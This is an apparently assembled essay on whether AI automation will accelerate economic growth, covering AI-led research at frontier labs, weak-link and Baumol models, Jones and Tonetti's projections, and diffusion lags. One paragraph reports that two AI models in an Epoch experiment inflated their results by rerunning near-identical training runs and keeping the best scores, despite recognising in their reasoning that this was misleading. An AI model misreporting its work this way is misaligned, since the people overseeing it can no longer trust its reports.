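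People who doubt that automating research would speed growth up usually cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the transistors on a chip had grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady only because companies kept hiring more researchers. If AI software follows the same pattern, the number of automated researchers will also have to keep growing just to maintain the present pace of progress.

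The economist Matt Clancy made a different objection to Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Clancy, who studies innovation, accepted that more research effort brings more ideas. But he argued that invention also involves experiments, trials and learning what works in the physical world, and AI that thinks faster does not make a clinical trial shorter. Besiroglu emphasized that AI workers, unlike human ones, can multiply as fast as investment allows, so the usual shortage of researchers would disappear. Their disagreement is mostly about how much of research AI could do. If experiments limit the pace of research, Clancy's objection applies most to medicine and materials and least to software, where a computer can run the experiments and AI already does some of the research.

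### What AI does for AI research now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work Claude led. The estimate builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a list of more than sixty research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

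If Claude did 26 percent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates that for this to be true, researchers must be getting about ten times as much done. Anthropic employees informally say twelve. AI progress comes from computing power as well as software, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software takes both researchers and computers for experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra's estimate is higher because later improvements are also harder to find.

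A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with 26 percent unless AI also greatly speeds up the work that people lead. It probably does, but the tenfold figure also depends heavily on METR's estimate of how much progress has sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, Cotra's steps would imply that researchers work only about three times as fast. For a more direct test, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. That is a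 large gain over a model released in February, but the study was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result.

Even if Cotra is right, getting more research done has strongly diminishing returns. Researchers who got ten times as much done sped up software progress two- to threefold and total progress about twofold. Problems get harder, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for that, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain that speed. Cotra expects it to grow, because better models help more. METR's evidence so far can show that AI speeds up research, but not yet whether each gain is large enough to produce a bigger one, which acceleration requires.

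Epoch AI tested whether AI can carry out a research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way of training a model. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

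Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although their reasoning had identified this as misleading. A company that relied on such research would need people to check all of it, which would cancel much of the time saved. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training but still did not match it, so carrying out a known idea was also a problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both answers.

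These results do not contradict Anthropic's. Claude can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks while people choose the projects and judge the results, and still fail when it has to do everything itself. The Epoch experiment also covered only one task, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. But in the model where progress accelerates, AI supplies nearly all of the research effort. By its own count, Anthropic was about a quarter of the way there in August.

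AI may soon be able to do the rest of the research too. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the work rose so steeply between February and August that almost any curve fitted to the data gives an early date. But AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. The remaining tasks include inventing new methods and judging whether a result is real, which the models in Epoch's experiment did worst at.

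## How the slowest tasks hold output back

When AI takes over most of a research project, the tasks left to people limit how fast the project can go. Economists call such tasks weak links and apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. This is one of the main reasons some people who expect very capable AI still forecast close to normal growth.

### From a chain to a formula

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, one failed step can ruin a whole production process. The 1986 Challenger disaster helped inspire the theory. The space shuttle broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), compares the economy to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour but the others keep it from going that fast.

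Suppose a company makes phones in five steps, from design to delivery, with 20 people on each step. Each step can handle 100 phones a day. If machines take over design and can do any amount of it, the company still sells only 100 phones a day, because the other four steps can't handle more. Sales rise only when the 20 designers move to those steps, each of which can then handle 125 phones a day. If machines take over four of the five steps, all 100 people can work on the last one, and the company sells 500 phones a day.

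In this company, extra design can't make up for a lack of delivery. Most tasks are easier to replace. A firm short of drivers can buy better software to plan routes, and customers can buy fewer phones and more apps. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about *σ* percent more of it relative to the other. When *σ* is 0, the proportions never change, and when it is 1, they change just enough to keep each task's share of spending constant.

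Growth economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at any scale, which gives the formula

*Y* = (*a*₁ × *Y*₁^−*m* + *a*₂ × *Y*₂^−*m* + …)^(−1/*m*), where *m* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are how much of each task is done, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are weights for each task's importance. Output is a kind of average in which the scarcest tasks count most. At an elasticity of 0.5, *m* is 1 and the formula becomes 1/*Y* = *a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + …. With two equally important tasks, doing ten times as much of one raises output by 82 percent. Doing a thousand times as much raises it by 99.8 percent, and doing an infinite amount only doubles it. At an elasticity of 1 or more, an infinite amount of any task would make output infinite.

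### Why fast growth in one industry fades

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that some services become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Price of Thinking gives the example of a string quartet, which takes as long to play today as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay has still risen with everyone else's, since otherwise they would find other work, so concerts have become more expensive relative to factory goods.

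Total growth is the average growth rate of every part of the economy, weighted by spending. If the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on a product as it gets cheaper, because they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. The fastest-growing industries therefore count for less in the average, and total growth moves toward the growth rate of whatever stays expensive.

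Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose productivity rises 20 percent a year, and half on services whose productivity rises 1 percent. Total growth starts at 10.5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, growth falls to 6.6 percent after ten years, 3.9 percent after twenty and 2.3 percent after thirty, even though productivity growth hasn't slowed in either industry. After thirty years, goods account for only 7 percent of spending.

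Something similar has happened in computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti found in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that the share of US business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected when the elasticity is below 1.

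### When AI makes some tasks free

Suppose that machines make a share *f* of all tasks free, that all tasks are equally important, and that every worker moves to the tasks that remain. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers. The free tasks also stop holding the others back, which multiplies output by a further (1/(1 − *f*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). Together, the two effects multiply output by

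(1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − *σ*))

At an elasticity of 0, as in the phone company example, output rises only because workers move to other tasks. At 0.5, the other effect is equally large, so the total gain is the square of the gain from moving workers alone.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
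| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

These gains are upper limits because they assume unlimited machine labor. If machines did a hundred times as much of the automated work as people do now, automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output by 53 instead of 100 at an elasticity of 0.5.

Workers also change occupations slowly, since a programmer can't become a nurse in a month. If nobody switched, making half of all tasks free would only double output with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and would raise it 35 percent with an elasticity of 0.3.

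Materials and energy could limit output even if machines did all the work. If the supply of an input that now accounts for 5 percent of costs could not grow, output could reach at most 20 times its current level with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 3.6 times with an elasticity of 0.3.

The best-known estimates for AI leave out the movement of workers. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, making it free would raise output by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 19 percent at 0.3. Conversable Economist uses the 19 percent figure to argue that AI will have modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

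But this calculation implies that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterward. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by about 48 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5. *Comment on Barnett 2025* cites a similar range, in which a thousandfold increase in remote workers at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise output 1.5 to 3 times, depending on how far people move between jobs.

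The comment also warns against using a constant elasticity for changes this large. Economists estimate the elasticity from data in which the supply of each kind of work changes slowly. If remote work became a thousand times as plentiful, tasks that had seemed easy to replace might turn out to be bottlenecks, and the elasticity could fall quickly. This is a good reason to treat the larger numbers in the table as illustrations.

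### Why the gains come late and close together

The growth from automation depends on what share of the remaining human work machines take over. If the automated share of all tasks rises by 2 percentage points every year and the elasticity is 0.3, each year's increase brings much more growth near the end than at the beginning.

| Automated share of tasks | Part of the remaining human tasks taken over | Growth in that year |
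|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 2% | 1/50 | 2.9% |
| From 50 to 52% | 1/25 | 6.0% |
| From 80 to 82% | 1/10 | 16% |
| From 90 to 92% | 1/5 | 38% |
| From 96 to 98% | 1/2 | 169% |

The slowest tasks hold growth back a lot while people still do much of the work, but only a little once machines do nearly all of it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reaches the same conclusion with a model in which full automation always raises output a hundredfold. The harder it is to replace one task with another, the later the growth arrives, because the last tasks to be automated hold output back until machines can do them.

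If machines instead took over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be steady. At an elasticity of 0.3, each percent they took over would add about 1.4 percent to output. Growth therefore depends most on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks.

### How fast automation has been

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this speed. They used official US statistics for private business since 1950 and for several industries, including farming, retail and computer manufacturing. There are no official counts of automated tasks, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years.

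By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing.

Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labor find an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower because part of the flexibility in those studies comes from firms automating more tasks.

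One study found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, growth in total factor productivity since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

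The weakest part of this work is the count of automated tasks. If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation might explain little of past growth. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers were likely to change for this reason.

### What Jones and Tonetti project

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. New ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

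The January draft, by Jones and Tonetti, uses an elasticity of 0.5 and assumes that automation continues its historical pattern. In that scenario, output per person is 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than if growth had stayed at its initial 1.4 percent a year. Growth reaches only 1.8 percent in 2040 and 4.3 percent in 2100. In the March draft, which uses an elasticity of 0.3, output is 13 percent higher in 2060 than under constant growth.

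They simulated three long-run futures. In the first, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite. In the second, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5 percent a year. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero. Output per person follows nearly the same path in all three for about 75 years, so people living through those years couldn't tell from GDP which future they were in. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by the two economists, describes this as a 75-year delay before explosive growth.

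Growth speeds up slowly because it starts from a low rate. According to a rule of thumb in Jones and Tonetti's slides, each doubling of income raises the growth rate by about a third. If growth starts at 1.4 percent a year, the first doubling takes about 43 years.

The March draft adds a much faster case, in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) raises projected growth in 2040 to 13 percent, with income 3.2 times its old trend. These dates are probably too early, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the U.S. rate since then.

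Neither case describes a world where AI surpasses people at nearly everything by 2030. If firms kept automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year, people would still do about 17 percent of all tasks in 2030 and 12 percent in 2050. Automation speeds up a little in the model, but the 4 percent figure is still based on AI continuing the trend of earlier machines. It would apply to the rapid scenario only if firms barely used the new AI for decades.

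### Objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that its basic parts would have been familiar ten years ago. The model follows Aghion, Jones and Jones in treating AI as one more step in automation, which lets economists learn from history. Coey thinks the last three to five years have brought important new information, and that some of the numbers the model treats as fixed may change as AI improves.

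One fair objection to the model is that it assumes each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, although companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. But companies had the same reasons in the past, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some of that effort. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it doesn't allow AI that improves AI to advance faster than other technology.

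Coey adds that AI could make researchers better at combining earlier work and choosing what to test. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti tested how much this might matter by assuming a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity from AI. This raised projected output in 2040 from 4 percent above trend to 22 percent. The forecast of a small gain by 2040 therefore depends on AI improving research no faster than earlier technology did.

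Coey would also include digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment much faster than the human population. This changes less than it seems to, because the model already lets machines replace people wherever machines are cheaper. Digital workers would matter if they could do the tasks that other machines can't.

Coey's last objection is that the model gives each task either to people or to machines, which leaves out people who work with AI. In the model, people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgment. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve by 2 percent a year, growth per person would not fall below about 2 percent, even if machines never took over their work.

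Jones and Tonetti do not seem to have replied to Coey. The March draft, which includes a faster case, came out 18 days after Coey's essay. It allows for a break with the past but makes none of the changes Coey suggested.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who expects 32 percent growth, mostly accepts the model but not the pace of automation it assumes. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and reads the slow version as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. McCluskey thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

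A low elasticity delays the gains for as long as human labor is the weak link. McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering after that, but this is only partly right, because it still determines how much scarce energy or land limits output.

### What could stay human

Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal or playing professional sports. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow. In the rapid scenario, robots can fix the plumbing in any home, so machines would be able to do most of these tasks. People could keep those tasks only for reasons other than ability.

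Laws could keep people working in courtrooms, clinics and cockpits. How much this slows output depends on what the law requires. A doctor who only has to sign each prescription can approve hundreds a day, so that rule would barely slow output. But if a doctor had to examine every patient in person, clinics could treat only as many patients as their doctors had time to see.

People's preference for human work may last longer. They still watch human chess players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades. Some will want a human teacher or priest however good the alternatives are. Human sports and concerts would not slow factory production, but if people spent a growing share of their income on them, Baumol's effect would still slow measured growth. Some of these preferences would probably weaken if the machine alternative cost a hundredth as much.

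Physical limits slow machines as well as people. Crops need a season to grow, no matter how many robots tend them. Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar constraints to be the main weak links after 2030. Investment can ease some of these constraints, for example by adding power plants, but building them takes time.

Even if people always do some of the work, output could rise a lot before growth slows. If the share of tasks that people do fell from 19 to 5 percent, and firms built enough machines to keep up, output per person would rise to about 6.7 times its starting level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At the historical rate of automation, this would take about 79 years and growth would be about 2.4 percent a year, which is close to normal. If it took 20 years, growth would be about 10 percent a year.

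## How quickly capable AI spreads through the economy

Growth will be much faster if machines take over most of the remaining human tasks in 20 years rather than 79. The pace of this takeover depends on how soon AI becomes able to do the tasks and on the diffusion lag, the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and doing much of it in practice. A longer lag spreads the same total gain over more years.

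### From a capable system to changed output

Suppose a company develops AI that reads chest scans better than any radiologist. Before a hospital can use it, a regulator must approve it. The hospital's lawyers then negotiate a contract, which has to settle who pays if the AI misses a tumor. Technicians connect the AI to the scanners and patient records, and for some months radiologists check every result, until the hospital trusts the AI to work alone. Output still hasn't changed, because the hospital can treat more patients only after it reorganizes, for example by moving radiologists to other work and adding surgeons to treat what the AI finds.

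If approval takes 12 months, the contract 6, the connection 12, the trial run 6 and the reorganization 12, and each step has to wait for the one before, a hospital needs four years to adopt AI. Very capable AI could do much of the legal, technical and planning work. If it cut the contract, the connection and the reorganization to a month each, the hospital would need 21 months, 18 of them for approval and the trial run.

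In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, and stresses the gap between a good AI model and a useful product. For example, if a hospital takes four years to adopt an AI that reads scans, good test scores are only the start of that process. If Narayanan is right about the pace, AI could surpass people at nearly everything in 2030 and growth could still look ordinary in 2035.

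### How long earlier technologies took

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 major technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Hobijn inferred each adoption date from the bend in a country's usage curve, since use of a new technology grows fastest at first and then slows.

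Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

The lags in this series measure when a technology arrives in a country, not when most firms use it, so extending the series doesn't show that AI will spread almost at once. The lags also depend on the chosen start date. The count for 4G starts with its commercial launch in 2009, but the count for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype in 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years. AI's lag would be much longer if counted from 1956, when researchers named the field, than from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

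The lags have also shortened much more slowly in rich countries, where they were shorter to begin with. In those countries, the lag fell by about 0.7 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, a rate that halves it in a century. The decline was about ten times as fast for technologies invented after 1990, but that estimate is based on only 12 observations.

Electricity in American factories is the best-documented case. Edison's first generating stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David that Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. They did not reach half until around 1920. David blamed the delay mainly on owners having no reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. The large gains came from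 buildings designed around electric motors, which architects and engineers also had to learn how to design.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity became much cheaper after 1914, as regional utilities took over from generators in individual factories. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time. By 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before, so factory owners had more reason to save labor.

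After three decades of growth below 1 percent a year, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Slow diffusion can therefore end in a burst of productivity growth, though this one was modest for the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity in the private economy rose about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year.

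Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, adds that tractors took 20 years to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt, and that telephone companies took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. Rinehart concludes that explosive growth would require businesses to adopt AI without friction and change their methods immediately. That condition is too strict, because AI that eventually raised output tenfold would bring growth of 30 percent a year even if adoption took nine years, though all of Rinehart's examples took far longer than that.

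### How much businesses use AI now

Every two weeks the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million. The share that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the measured share to about 18 percent. It ranged between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The latest figure is 25.0 percent overall and above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

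On this trend, half of American businesses will use AI in about three years. The newest readings may not be exactly comparable with earlier ones, because the Census Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its October questionnaire to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau study, analyzes survey answers from November 2025 to January 2026. The survey counts a business as using AI even if it used a chatbot only once, to write an advertisement. Of the businesses that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, and two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks. Two percent of all firms had cut jobs because of AI. The firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers, partly because large firms use AI more.

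Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18 percent of firms using AI with the 41 percent of individuals who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

Firms' use of AI has so far had little effect on their employment or productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69 percent of their firms, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three. Light use may partly explain the small effect so far. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

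These surveys don't show how long firms would take to adopt AI that could do nearly everything. A restaurant may sensibly ignore a chatbot because it can't cook. Use is low in 2026 partly because adoption takes time and partly because AI can't yet do most of the work.

Even a firm that uses AI wherever it can may not produce much more. AI already writes code very well, for example, but the firm still has to turn that code into a product.

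Suppose a software firm writes code 2.8 times as fast but does everything else at the old speed. If coding is about 36 percent of its work, the firm releases only about 30 percent more software (1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3). The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. Customers also might not want that much more software.

### What holds each industry back

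The figures below are each industry's approximate share of US output, measured by value added (what an industry produces minus what it buys from others). Together, the six industries make up a little over a third of the economy.

| Industry | Share of output | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | Deciding what to build, and checking it |
| Professional services | 8% | Liability and licensing |
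| Health care | 8% | Approval, licensing and payment rules |
| Construction | 4–5% | Capable robots, then permits |
| Transport and warehousing | 3% | Safety rules and replacing vehicles |
| Government | 11% | Law, purchasing rules and little competition |

Professional services face the fewest physical obstacles to adopting AI. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, cites national Census figures that place them among the leaders in AI use, along with information, education and finance, and well ahead of construction, transport and agriculture. But a company pays its auditor partly for a signature that investors can rely on and for someone to sue if the accounts are wrong. AI can do an audit long before the law lets it sign one, and a careful partner who expects to be liable will want to check the work before signing.

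In health care, a lack of insurance coverage can delay the use of AI even after a regulator approves it. A clinic earns its income from visits and procedures that insurers agree to pay for, and it loses money on an AI consultation that no insurer covers. Government agencies don't lose customers to faster agencies, so competition doesn't push them to change, and buying a system under their purchasing rules can take longer than a generation of AI models lasts.

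Regulation can limit where machines are used even after they reach human level at a physical job. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published comparisons in which its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but regulators in states such as California still decide where the cars may carry passengers.

Regulators have reasons for caution even when injury figures are good. Waymo produced the comparisons itself, and its cars share software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. A police officer can take one bad driver off the road without stopping the others. Regulators of AI in other jobs will face the same problem, and some will stop a whole fleet because of a rare failure, even if the fleet is safer on average.

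Construction needs robots that can work on a cluttered site that changes every day. The robots in wide use mostly repeat the same movements in factories, which is much simpler. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation worldwide at the end of 2024, after factories installed 542,000 that year (*World Robotics 2025*). A general-purpose robot good enough for the rapid scenario would be a new product, and its makers would have to expand production from a small base.

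Local politics can also delay the construction of data centers. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. So far they have probably caused more data centers to move than to be canceled. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs linked to data centers have risen 319,000 above the trend for other construction since 2022, up from the bank's estimate of 212,000 last June.

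### A fast third and a slow rest

Suppose AI spreads quickly through cognitive work, about a third of the economy, and output there grows 30 percent a year while output elsewhere grows 1 percent. Total growth is at first 10.7 percent (1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 1). If the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is below 1, the fast-growing part's share of spending then shrinks, which lowers total growth. This is Baumol's effect.

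| Years after the start | Fast part's share of spending (elasticity 0.5) | Total growth (elasticity 0.5) | Total growth (elasticity 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 12% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output after ten years is about 44 percent higher than if the whole economy had grown 1 percent a year. It can never be more than 50 percent higher, however much the fast industries produce. The boom therefore raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, even though the fast industries never slow down.

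Growth recovers if AI spreads to the slow industries. If half of them joined the fast group after five years, growth would jump from 4.6 to about 17 percent. It would fall to about 9 percent by year ten, and if the remaining industries joined then, it would reach 30 percent. The last industries to adopt AI matter most because by then they account for most spending. A long lag in construction or health care would therefore hold back total growth far more than their current shares of output suggest.

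### Why the lag could be much shorter

In the past, people had to do all the work of adopting a new technology. A company that bought computers in 1985 had to hire technicians, buy specialized software and train its staff. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that AI able to do knowledge work could do all of this itself. The day after a company signs a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning training for the employees who will work with it. The shortage of experienced architects and engineers that held back electric factories would not recur, because the AI would supply the expertise needed to adopt it.

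Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, including the revenue of the companies that sell it. He attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. He is fairly optimistic even about regulation, since regulators delayed Waymo by only about five years and AI can build a record in jobs that need no approval.

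If AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2029, on its way to the rapid scenario, Alexander's odds would give it a one-in-four chance of doing half of all knowledge work by 2032 and an even chance by 2039. The surveyed economists are far more cautious, expecting people to use generative AI in only 62 percent of working hours by 2050 even in the rapid scenario. Alexander's odds are a personal judgment, cover only knowledge work, and include futures in which AI stays near the 90 percent mark for years. He thinks that once AI is superintelligent, its ability to organize its own adoption outweighs everything else, so his odds of a short gap between capability and adoption should be higher in the rapid scenario.

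AI may not manage its own adoption so smoothly. The managers who decide whether to adopt it may lose their own jobs if they do. Employees hold much of a company's knowledge in their heads, and they have little reason to explain it to their replacement. Fast progress can slow adoption, because a firm that expects much better AI next year may put off an expensive reorganization. Firms have less reason to wait if they rent AI by the month and can switch to a better model without changing anything else.

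New firms avoid most of these problems because they have no staff to retrain and no old systems to connect, just as the owner of a new factory in the 1920s had no steam engine to write off. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more. If companies run mostly by AI had 1 percent of an industry's sales and doubled their share every year, they would have more than half after six years. That could happen in advertising or accounting software. It is much less likely in hospitals, which need a permit to open in many states, or in electricity, where a single utility often has a legal monopoly.

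The effect of the lag on growth also depends on the size of the eventual gain. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, so growth peaks when adoption is half complete. The table is based on normal growth of 2 percent and a gain in output that rises in proportion to adoption. The lag is the time adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent.

| Time from 10 to 90 percent adoption | Growth in the peak year if AI adds 50 percent to output | Growth in the peak year if AI raises output tenfold |
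|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18% | 129% |
| 10 years | 6.6% | 31% |
| 20 years | 4.3% | 16% |
| 50 years | 2.9% | 7.3% |

With a 50 percent gain, growth stays far from explosive even if adoption takes only three years. With a tenfold gain, growth passes 30 percent at Alexander's median lag of ten years, and even adoption as slow as electricity's would bring faster growth than the economists expect. The diffusion lag alone can't justify a forecast of 3.5 percent, because adoption would have to take roughly 170 years to go from 10 to 90 percent for growth to stay that low in the peak year of a tenfold gain.

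### Delays that better AI would not remove

AI that surpasses people at nearly everything could write contracts, connect systems and redesign work in days, but governments would still decide how long its approval takes. They can move quickly when they want to. American regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although vaccines had usually taken many years. A country that saw a rival growing 15 percent a year might speed up AI approval in the same way, but voters who expected to lose their jobs might demand slower approval.

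Gathering evidence takes time too, however capable the AI is. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (3 / 1.2 × 100 million). A fleet ten times as large would cover that distance in a tenth of the time, but a cautious regulator won't allow the larger fleet until it has seen the evidence. AI could build better simulations, but they would help only if the regulator accepted them. The problem hardly exists in copywriting and is worst where failures are rare and serious, as in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

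The longest delay is probably the time it takes to build things. Some of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues argued that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and AI can plan a power plant much faster than anyone can build one. Suppose factories make a million general-purpose robots in 2030. If production doubles every year, the total number built passes 100 million in 2036. If production grows 50 percent a year, the total passes 100 million in 2039, and at 20 percent a year, in 2046. Robots that help build robot factories could push growth toward the faster rates, as long as mines and chip plants kept up.

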